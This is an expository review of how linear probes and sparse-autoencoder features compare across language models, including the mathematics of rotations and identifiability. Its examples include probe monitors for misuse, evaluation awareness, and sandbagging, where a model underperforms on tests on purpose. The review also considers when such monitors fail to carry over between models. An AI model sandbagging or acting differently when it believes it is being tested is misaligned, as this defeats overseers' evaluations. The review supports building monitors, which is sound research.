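# Comparing probe directions and learned representations across language models

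## Linear probes and the puzzle of weak agreement

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers use probes to study what information a model's internal states contain, and developers have begun to use them as monitors. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) develops probes that flag cyber misuse of Google's Gemini models. Probes fitted separately on different models often detect the same property about equally well, but when researchers compare the probes with one another, they often find weak agreement or none.

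### Activations, layers and width

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes an update from the current vector and the surrounding text, then adds it to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation. The number of coordinates in an activation is the model's width, d.

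Language models differ in width and number of layers, which designers choose before training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, while Llama-3.3-70B, with 70 billion, has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Because layer counts differ, papers often give a layer's relative depth, which is its number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 31 of 80 has a relative depth of 0.39, which corresponds to about layer 12 in a 32-layer model.

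### Fitting a probe

A linear probe gives an activation h the score w·h + b, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. To score a text of many tokens, the researcher also needs a rule, such as averaging the token scores or using only the last one. The probe direction is w scaled to length one, which doesn't change how the probe ranks texts.

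To fit a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the property, runs them through the model, and stores the activations from one layer. The model's weights do not change. There are two common ways to find w.

Logistic regression turns each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the w and b that make the known labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The mean-difference method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and scales the result to length one, which requires no search. To give yes-or-no answers, it also needs a threshold, which *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places midway between the average scores of the two classes.

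*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the usual reason for using a linear probe rather than a more powerful classifier. A nonlinear classifier can reach high accuracy with a complicated boundary that doesn't correspond to any direction in the residual stream.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Most papers report a probe's accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three positive texts score 3.1, 1.2 and 0.9, and two negative texts score 1.0 and 0.4. The positive text scores higher in five of the six positive–negative pairs (all except 0.9 against 1.0), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value of 0.2 means the ranking is mostly backwards, and flipping the sign of w would raise it to 0.8.

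A linear probe's AUROC can vary considerably with how the probe is trained. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a median AUROC of 0.944 across a range of datasets for ordinary logistic regression, but 0.814 for a linear probe trained with settings tuned for much larger probes.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction, and equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the dot product is 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are perpendicular. Cosine similarity requires both vectors to have the same number of coordinates. AUROC doesn't have this restriction because it compares scores with labels, so a researcher can compute it for any model and compare the results.

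### Similar accuracy across models

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. They used about 8,000 synthetic texts for training and tested the probes on six datasets of other kinds, including medical transcripts, tool-use dialogues and prompts written to elicit harmful behaviour. They chose each model's probe layer by cross-validation on the synthetic data. Mean AUROC was 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 on Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B. The largest model is about nine times the size of the smallest, and its mean AUROC was about 0.03 higher.

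These were attention probes, which use one learned vector to weight each token and another to score it. They therefore have no single direction to compare between models. On Llama-3.3-70B, though, a plain probe that uses one vector and averages its scores over all tokens did only slightly worse.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a comparable result using only single-vector probes. The study paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and fitted logistic probes to tell them apart. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong answers imitate common human errors, the AUROC at each model's best layer ranged from 0.904 to 0.915 across three models. Each test set had only about 80 texts, so differences of 0.01 are well within sampling error and the order of the three models is not meaningful. On FEVER, a set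 of claims checked against Wikipedia, the range was wider, from 0.921 to 0.960.

| Property | Model | Layers | Width | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes (McKenzie and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.887 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 5,376 | 0.913 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 8,192 | 0.916 |
| Truthful answer, TruthfulQA (Aiersilan) | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.914 |
| | Mistral-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.904 |
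| | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 0.915 |

Evaluation awareness is a harder case. In probe research, the term means that a model's activations distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied it only in Llama-3.3-70B. One of their training sets consists of questions such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated, each followed once by "yes" and once by "no". They used the mean difference between the activations at the two answers as the probe direction, then scored new prompts by averaging the dot product of this direction with the activations over all tokens. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark with labelled test and deployment prompts. Random directions reached 0.517, and a classifier based only on prompt length reached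 0.584.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on 15 models from four families (Gemma, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1), with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found a usable signal in all four families and claimed that it grows with model size along a power law. Two of their choices weaken that claim. They plotted the distance of AUROC from 0.5, which counts a backwards ranking as a success. They also left out the Qwen models, saying that the training data might contain benchmark questions, and their appendix shows that Qwen does not follow the trend.

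In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) rechecked the earlier result on 11 models, six of them from Qwen 2.5, and found no power law. AUROC went up and down as size increased in Qwen 2.5, and in Gemma 2 it declined from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Apart from Qwen, the two papers tested different generations of models, so Manek's numbers do not directly contradict the earlier ones, but they make a general law hard to believe.

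Every model in Manek's set still gave a best AUROC above 0.5, and three models from different families scored similarly: 0.660 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.694 for Llama 3.2 3B. The lowest values deserve less trust. With 200 test items in each class, a probe that detects nothing would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.03 by chance, and each figure is the highest across all of a model's layers on the same items. Such a maximum can be fragile. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the best layer of Gemma 3 4B reaches 0.75, while the layers on either side of it reach 0.44. Similar accuracy across models is therefore well supported for high-stakes conversations and truthful answers, but less so for evaluation awareness.

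### Weak agreement and its candidate explanations

Probes can detect a property about equally well in several models yet agree weakly when they score the same texts, so equal accuracy may not mean that the models represent the property in the same way. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) fitted mean-difference probes for empathy, defined as the willingness to set a task aside for someone in need, on Phi-3-mini (width 3,072), Qwen2.5-7B (3,584) and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B (4,096). On 30 held-out texts, the probes at the best layers reached an AUROC of 1.00 for Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 for Dolphin. On 12 further texts, the correlation with Phi-3's probe scores was −0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Dolphin.

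The correlations cannot show that the models encode empathy in different coordinates, as Cadile concludes. A Qwen probe has 3,584 weights and can only score Qwen's own activations, so the correlations compare lists of scores. Rotating Qwen's coordinates and its probe together would leave every one of those scores unchanged. The correlations are also imprecise because they use only twelve texts. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5 for Qwen and from −0.4 to 0.7 for Dolphin. The near-perfect AUROC is less impressive than it looks, since one in twenty random directions in Phi-3 scored above roughly 0.86 on the same small test.

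Agreement between probes can mean that they rank the same texts similarly or that their directions have a high cosine similarity, and a result about one does not establish the other. The puzzle is mainly about directions. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have a width of 4,096, so the cosine between their probe directions can be computed without first aligning the models' coordinates. The cosine is undefined for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B because their widths differ. For separately trained models of equal width, the cosine without alignment is typically near zero.

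There are five candidate explanations, and more than one may hold at once:

- The models use different coordinates, since nothing in training ties a given coordinate of one model to the same coordinate of another.
- The fitting methods pick different directions, so that logistic regression and the mean difference can return different vectors even from identical activations.
- The directions are noisy estimates, because a few hundred labelled texts may suffice for an accurate classifier without pinning down thousands of weights.
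- Each model encodes the property redundantly, in several directions that would each serve, and a probe settles on one of them or on a mixture.
- The models compute the property differently, reaching similar accuracy from different information or by different steps.

### Why the answer matters

Anyone who uses a probe as a monitor has to decide whether to refit it or carry it over when a new model replaces the old one. Probes are attractive because they take little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that theirs need about a million times less than a language model reading the same conversation. Refitting a probe is also easy if labelled examples exist. Anyone can write or collect examples for a topic such as medical risk, but examples of dangerous behaviour by the model itself may be scarce or missing. A detector carried over from an older model would be most useful in those cases.

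Such reuse sometimes works without any adjustment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour fitted on one fine-tuned model scored above chance on another in all 30 ordered pairs tested. For unrelated models, the prospects depend on why their probe directions agree only weakly. If only the coordinates differ, an engineer could in principle translate the old probe into the new model's coordinates. If the models compute the property differently, a translated probe might work on familiar texts but fail on new ones. A failed probe still produces scores, without any warning, as long as the models' widths match.

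The same uncertainty applies to generalizing from a single model. Nguyen and colleagues found their best evaluation-awareness probes at layers 23 and 24 of 80, a relative depth of about 0.3, but other language models may not represent the distinction at that depth. In Manek's measurements, the best layer is at a relative depth of 0.97 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.02 in Qwen 2.5 14B, although the two models are from the same family and their AUROCs differ by less than 0.04.

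## Mathematical limits on comparing directions between models

Two models can represent a property in the same way even if the cosine between their probe directions is near zero. This is because the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, and rotating one model's coordinates changes the cosine without changing that model's outputs. This section gives a proof, derives the cosines expected by chance, and covers how much can be inferred about two models' activations from their outputs.

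### The rotation argument

Take a model A and a model B whose activation on every text is A's activation rotated, so that h_B = Qh_A. Here Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that multiplying by it preserves all lengths and angles. In symbols, QᵀQ is the identity matrix. If w is a probe direction for A, then Qw is a probe direction for B, and its score on any text is

(Qw)·(Qh_A) = wᵀQᵀQh_A = w·h_A.

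Suppose a second model's activations are the first model's activations multiplied by an orthogonal matrix Q. A probe with unit direction w in the first model and a probe with direction Qw in the second give every text the same score, so their AUROCs are equal. The cosine between the two directions is w·Qw, which can be anything from −1 to 1 depending on Q. For example, a 90-degree rotation in two dimensions takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine is zero.

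Fitting a new probe on B would give the same Qw. The difference between B's two class means is Q times the difference between A's. Logistic regression also gives Qw if its penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, since rotation leaves lengths unchanged.

An engineer could build model B from a real transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Each weight matrix that writes to the residual stream gets an extra rotation by Q, and each matrix that reads from it first undoes that rotation. The rotations cancel, so B gives the same output as A on every text. This works only if the engineer first adjusts the model's normalisation, as McCann (2026) notes in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. Before a layer reads the residual stream, most models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by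 a learned gain. Rotation doesn't affect the division but does interfere with the gains, so the engineer has to merge the gains into the next weight matrix before adding the rotations. This merge doesn't change the output.

A raw cosine near zero can occur whether two models' representations are unrelated or identical up to a rotation. A high raw cosine between separately trained models would be more informative, because a random rotation almost never produces one. If the models have different widths, a researcher could pad the shorter vector with zeros to compute a cosine, but its value would depend on where the zeros were added.

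Raw probe transfer has the same weakness. Scoring B's activations with A's probe gives w·Qh_A = (Qᵀw)·h_A, the score A's own activations would get from a randomly rotated direction. Transfer should therefore do about as well as a random direction, which is usually close to guessing. A random direction can still score well on a small test, as it sometimes did in Cadile's empathy data. A later section covers attempts at raw transfer between a Llama and a Mistral model.

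### The chance level of a cosine

If Q is a uniformly random rotation, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction. In coordinates where w is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine between w and u = Qw is u₁, the first coordinate of u. Its mean is 0 because u and −u are equally likely. The squares of all d coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry they have equal means, so the mean of u₁² is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

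The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.125 at a width of 64, 0.044 at 512, 0.017 at 3,584 and 0.016 at 4,096. For large d the distribution is close to normal, so at a width of 3,584 about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033, and a cosine of 0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero. Whether a cosine is near zero should therefore be judged relative to 1/√d. This baseline applies to directions related by a random rotation. Two directions in the same model share its coordinates and can have much larger cosines for reasons unrelated to the properties they detect.

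### Sandbagging probes for Gemma and Qwen

Mitra's December 2025 blog post, *I Trained Probes to Catch AI Models Sandbagging*, illustrates how a cosine near zero can mislead. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. The post has public code but was not peer-reviewed, and its data consist of 32 pairs of prompts that Mitra wrote. In one pair, both prompts ask for 15 × 23, but the first is presented as an official evaluation and includes a warning not to appear too capable, while the second is presented as a question asked out of curiosity. Mitra acknowledges that sandbagging induced by prompts may differ from sandbagging that a model learns in training.

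The probes reached a test accuracy of 100% on Gemma-2-9B and 93% on Qwen2.5-7B. Without refitting, the Gemma probe reached 60% on Qwen and the Qwen probe reached 50% on Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. The cosine between the two sandbagging directions was −0.0016. Mitra concluded that each model encodes sandbagging differently. The forum version, *sandbagging is linearly separable in transformer activations*, adds that there is no universal sandbagging detector.

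Mitra doesn't give the models' widths, but Gemma and Qwen are both 3,584 dimensions wide, so the cosine between their directions is defined. (Mistral-7B, the third model in the study, is wider, which probably explains why the transfer results cover only Gemma and Qwen.) At this width, the cosine of −0.0016 is about a tenth of a standard deviation from zero, and roughly 92% of random pairs of directions would have a cosine farther from zero. A cosine near zero is expected for two separately trained models, whether or not they represent sandbagging alike.

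The transfer figures add little evidence. Even if Mitra scored all 64 prompts, the accuracy from guessing would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so 60% is not clearly better than chance. An accuracy of exactly 50% can also come from a bad threshold. If one model's activations are much larger than the other's, a transferred probe may give every prompt the same label and so score 50% on a balanced set. AUROC would not have this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

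Mitra's advice to fit a separate probe for each model is sound for anyone who can't translate between the models' coordinates. The claim that the models encode sandbagging differently may be true, but neither the cosine nor the failed transfer supports it.

### One architecture trained from different seeds

The rotation argument shows that different coordinates could explain a low cosine. McCann, an independent researcher, tested whether they do in practice, using two sets of models that differ only in their random training seed. The first set consists of two-layer models of width 64 trained on bracket matching. The second consists of nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small open language model of width 512 from the research group EleutherAI.

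McCann used sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, in which an encoder computes coefficients z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc) from the activation x, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and each d_j its decoder vector. The usual measure of quality is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than the average, and negative for anything worse.

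McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia model and applied it to the others. Mean explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third of the six layers onward. McCann then fitted an orthogonal Procrustes map R for each pair of models. R is the rotation or reflection that brings one model's activations closest to the other's on the same texts. With only this correction, the same autoencoder's explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

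This is good evidence that a rotation accounts for much of the mismatch, but explained variance overstates how well the features match. On the bracket-matching models, the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A high score after rotation could therefore come from aligning the directions in which activations vary most. McCann's stricter test correlates each feature's strength on one model's activations with its strength on the other's. On Pythia, the mean correlation at each layer rose from between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Even after this large improvement, many features don't respond to the same tokens in both models.

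#### Is the rotation random?

McCann makes the stronger claim that R is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation. The accompanying forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists this claim as one of two that most need scrutiny.

The first piece of evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. A random rotation should give about √(2d), which is 32 for Pythia-70m, and the mean over 56 combinations of model pair and layer was 31.99. The squared distance equals 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is the cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated image. A distance near 32 therefore shows only that these cosines average about zero. A matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, with the last moving to the front, is not random,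 but it has zeros on its diagonal and would also give exactly 32.

McCann's second test uses the eigenvalues of R, which give its angles of rotation. These angles are spread almost evenly around the circle, as they would be for a random rotation. The matrix that shifts every coordinate along by one would also pass this test, because its angles are perfectly evenly spaced, but a third check rules it out. The permutation matrix closest to R, which represents the best one-to-one matching of coordinates, is at a distance of 29.6 from R, about what a random rotation would give. Together the tests make it unlikely that most coordinates in one Pythia model have a counterpart in another, which is all the rotation argument needs. They can't establish that R is uniformly random in every respect.

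#### A conflict with the decoder cosines

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model and compared the decoder vectors without aligning them. The average cosine similarity between a vector in one dictionary and its best match in the other was 0.91 to 0.93. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of the vectors had a match above 0.5.

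If one model's activations are a random rotation R of the other's, matching features should have decoder vectors d and Rd, whose cosine is typically within a few hundredths of zero. Even the best match in a dictionary of 4,096 random vectors, eight times the width, would have an average cosine of only about 0.16. McCann's explanation is that the decoder vectors align while the encoder reads from a rotated frame. That can't be right if the decoder vectors represent the models' features, because the decoder has to rebuild activations in the same coordinates that the encoder reads.

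A more likely explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and changed little during training. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder vectors stay near their random starting values while the training loss levels off. When they forced each vector to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, the autoencoders still reconstructed their inputs nearly as well as fully trained ones. If two copies of a starting vector drifted independently and each kept a cosine of 0.96 with it, their cosine with each other would be about 0.92, the value McCann found.

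Results from single models also make the high cosines look suspicious. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations from different starting values shared only 30% of their features. EleutherAI found about 53% in a similar test on Pythia-160m. It would be odd for autoencoders trained on different models to agree more closely than that. The comparison is not exact, because McCann used an older type of autoencoder that the 2025 paper found more stable across starting values. It is unconfirmed whether McCann's autoencoders shared a starting dictionary. Retraining them from different ones would test whether a shared start explains the high cosines.

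The high decoder cosines therefore don't refute the rotation and aren't good evidence of shared features. McCann also says that earlier comparisons of autoencoders across models relied almost entirely on raw decoder cosines, but at least one, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), did not. It proposes that the features of different models form similar spaces under measures that rotation doesn't affect.

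McCann's results apply less directly to probe directions than to autoencoders. McCann steered Pythia models using mean-difference vectors for properties such as positive sentiment, taken from another copy, and found that the unrotated vectors did not have their usual effect. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first but only predicts that this will help.

### How arbitrary the coordinates are

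The rotation argument assumes that no coordinate is special. Researchers call a set of coordinates a privileged basis when something in the architecture or training treats each coordinate separately, which can favor storing a property on a single coordinate. The inner neurons of a layer form a privileged basis because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The residual stream mostly doesn't have one, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices that can absorb any rotation.

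Training could still favour some coordinates, though plain gradient descent would do so only through the gains. Developers usually draw the starting weights from a distribution with no preferred direction, and rotating those weights rotates every later step of gradient descent in the same way. Each rotated version of a trained model is then as likely as the original, so the rotation between two independent runs would be uniformly random.

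Most developers instead use Adam or a related optimiser, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so the result depends on the coordinates. For example, if the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step has the same size for both and runs along (1, 1), at an angle to the gradient. If rotating the coordinates turns the same gradient into (5, 0), Adam's first step runs along (1, 0), in line with the gradient. Training can therefore take a different course after the rotation.

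Normalisation has a similar effect. RMSNorm's gains scale each coordinate separately. An engineer can merge them into other weights after training, but during training the optimiser adjusts them one coordinate at a time. LayerNorm, an older method that Pythia uses, also subtracts the average of all coordinates from each one, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Adjacent weights can absorb this step too.

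Some evidence suggests that individual coordinates do carry meaning. *Bag of Dims*, a paper from Amazon, reports detecting 175 categories of token with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 by counting only how many coordinates have the expected sign. A trained probe improved on this by only 0.018 and put its weight on individual coordinates. The probe's weights are stronger evidence than the success of signs alone, because signs preserve much of the information in any coordinate system. Replacing each coordinate of a random vector with its sign gives a vector whose cosine with the original is about 0.8. The categories were properties of single tokens without context, so the result may not hold for properties that depend on context, such as deception.

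Even a strongly privileged basis would not make the raw cosine meaningful between models. Adam applies the same update rule to every coordinate, so nothing determines which property ends up on which coordinate, or with which sign. Suppose B has A's coordinates in a random order with random signs, and let w be a unit-length probe in A. The cosine between w and the matching probe in B is then a sum of terms ±w_i·w_j, where j is the coordinate that lands in place of i. Because the signs are random, the mean is zero and the products of different terms average to zero, which leaves a variance of 1/d, exactly as for a random rotation. The shape of the distribution can differ, though. If a probe puts all its weight on one coordinate, the cosine is almost always exactly 0 and rarely 1 or −1.

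Shared training history makes a bigger difference. McCann compared two checkpoints of one Pythia run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000, and found that the best rotation between them was at distance 16.81 from the identity. By the formula above, the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its image is 0.72, compared with about zero for separate runs. This result covers one layer of one model, but it fits the expectation that coordinates persist within a run. Fine-tuned versions of the same model start from identical coordinates, so it can be meaningful to compare their probes by cosine, or to use one version's probe on another, without aligning the models first.

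### Models with identical outputs

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that, under strict conditions, two models that behave identically must have the same last activations before the output, up to a change of coordinates.

A language model turns its final activation into probabilities using one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Write f(x) for the final activation on a text x, after the last normalisation, and g(y) for the output vector of token y. The probability that y comes next is

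p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Both models have this form and the same width M.
- They give identical probabilities to every token after every text.
- Each model's output vectors are diverse enough that M differences between pairs of them, taken for the same token pairs in both models, are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others).

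The third assumption requires at least M + 1 tokens and is easy to satisfy. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a width in the hundreds or low thousands. Under these assumptions, there is a single invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A·f(x) for every text x.

The proof compares the probabilities of two tokens, a and b. In the ratio p(a|x)/p(b|x), the sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). Since the models give equal probabilities, this number is the same for both:

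(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

Each token pair thus gives one linear measurement of the final activation, and its value is the same in both models. Placing the difference vectors for M such pairs in the columns of two matrices, L′ and L, combines the M equations into L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). By the third assumption L′ is invertible, so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is A, and it doesn't depend on the text.

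Every linear probe on one model's final activation therefore has an exact counterpart on the other's. The probe w on f(x) gives the same score as the probe (Aᵀ)⁻¹w on f′(x), but the cosine between the two probe vectors can again take any value.

Unlike a rotation, A can stretch some directions and shrink others, and then the fitting method matters. The mean difference δ becomes Aδ in the second model, which is generally not the vector that reproduces the original scores. Suppose a property shifts two coordinates equally, so that δ = (1, 1), and the second model stores the first coordinate at ten times the scale. Its mean difference is (10, 1), so the probe's score is 100 times the original first coordinate plus the second. This probe nearly ignores the evidence in the second coordinate and may be less accurate, although the two models contain the same information and have identical outputs.

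The theorem covers only the final activation, whereas the best probes often read much earlier layers, such as layer 4 of 42 for Mitra's Gemma probe. Two models could compute equal final activations by different steps. The theorem also doesn't apply to models of different widths. If both models meet the diversity condition for activations as well as for output vectors, their widths determine the rank of their tables of log-probabilities, so models of different widths can't have identical outputs. As *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out, the result relates two learned representations to each other and not to the true variables behind the data. It doesn't guarantee that either model has a direction for truth or deception.

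### Models with nearly identical outputs

No two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities. In experiments by Roeder and colleagues, representations came closer to being linearly related as datasets and networks grew. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly equal output probabilities do not guarantee that representations are close to linearly related.

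They measured the difference between two models' outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p′) when tokens are drawn from the first model's probabilities p, and p′ are the second model's probabilities. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. They proved that if there are at least M + 1 possible outputs, then for any positive number, however small, there are two models whose KL divergence is below it but whose final activations are not close to being linear transformations of each other.

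The proof constructs such a pair. In the first model, all output vectors have the same length ρ but different directions, and each activation lies closest to the output vector of the correct token. The second model has the same output vectors but assigns them to different tokens. Each activation moves with its token's vector and keeps the same angle to it, so the correct token remains the most probable. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the correct token, and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. The activations don't change with ρ, so the difference between the two models' activations stays the same.

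A small example of this construction has width 2 and four tokens. For each token, the table lists the activation for texts followed by that token. The token's output vector is ρ times that activation.

| Next token | Activation in model 1 | Activation in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

No linear map takes the first column of activations to the second. In model 1 the activations for A and C are opposite, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in model 2 they are at right angles. The KL divergence is still about 0.00045 at ρ = 10 and 0.00000004 at ρ = 20.

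Models 1 and 2 give nearly the same outputs, but a linear probe can detect whether the next token is A or B only in model 1. The direction (1, 1) detects this perfectly in model 1. In model 2, any direction gives A and B opposite scores and also gives C and D opposite scores, so every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The similar probe accuracies that researchers find across models for high-stakes conversations and truthful answers therefore don't follow from similar outputs alone.

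The gap between the two theorems comes from improbable tokens. Roeder's proof uses the ratios between all token probabilities, including tiny ones, but KL divergence weights each token by its probability. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but the token adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence, even though the ratios involving such tokens determine the geometry of the activations.

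This construction requires models that put nearly all their probability on one answer for every input. Language models usually spread their probability over several plausible next words, and a small KL divergence then fixes more of the ratios. The theorem therefore proves that dissimilar representations are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are among language models. Outside language modeling, Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and found some that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations.

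Nielsen and colleagues also proved that similar outputs guarantee similar representations when they replaced KL divergence with a distance based on differences between log-probabilities, which is more sensitive to improbable tokens. If two models are within ε on this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations, after allowing for a linear map, is at most 2Mε, where M is the width. The guarantee therefore weakens as width increases. At a width of 3,584 the bound is 7,168ε, so the outputs would have to match extremely closely for it to be useful. In their experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar representations, so the bound may be pessimistic.

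*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends this approach to representations that match only up to an error tolerance. It also proves that, under its assumptions, an unknown rotation can be removed with independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates in which the data are as statistically independent as possible. Only the order and signs of the coordinates then remain undetermined. Its experiments on pre-trained models support the result. Where it holds, a researcher could compare probe directions after matching coordinates one by one, without fitting a full map between the models.

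## Tests inside one model

Two probes fitted on the same model share its coordinates, so a low cosine between them must come from the fitting method, the texts, or the way the model stores the property, not from a rotation of the coordinates. These causes also affect comparisons between models, and aligning the models' coordinates doesn't remove them. If two good probes for one model have a low cosine, a higher cosine between probes for two different models would be surprising.

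### The Fisher discriminant and the mean difference

The mean difference δ ignores how much activations vary within each class, although this variation affects how well a probe works. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary, separately and together, among examples with the same label. A probe w puts the two classes' average scores w·δ apart, and the scores within a class have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The separation in standard deviations is therefore

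D(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same variance, the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger D then always means a higher AUROC.

Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns the separation into the dot product of u with Σ^(−1/2)δ, divided by the length of u. This is largest when u points along Σ^(−1/2)δ, so the best w points along Σ⁻¹δ, the Fisher discriminant. This direction is the same as that of the mean difference if activations vary equally in all directions, but usually not otherwise.

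Suppose two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and each separates the classes by 3 standard deviations, so the mean difference δ is (30, 3). A probe along δ relies almost entirely on coordinate 1. The Fisher discriminant divides each entry of δ by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.3, 3). The larger weight on coordinate 2 offsets its smaller scale, so both coordinates contribute equally to the score. The AUROC is 0.984 for the mean difference and 0.999 for the Fisher discriminant, but the cosine between the two directions is only 0.20. If the scales differ by a factor of 100, the cosine drops to 0.02 and the AUROCs hardly change.

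This example is the extreme case. A cosine near zero between δ and Σ⁻¹δ requires very uneven variances. If the largest variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, Kantorovich's inequality implies that the cosine is at least 2√κ/(κ + 1), which is 0.20 for κ = 100 and 0.02 for κ = 10,000.

Logistic regression can give either direction or something in between. It gives the Fisher discriminant with unlimited data from normally distributed classes that share a covariance matrix. It gives the mean difference when the classes are balanced and the penalty on large weights is very strong. Such a penalty keeps the weights near zero, so every predicted probability stays near ½ and w points along the sum of (y − ½)h over all examples, where y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. This sum is proportional to δ. If there are fewer examples than coordinates and the classes are perfectly separable,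 logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes as the penalty goes to zero.

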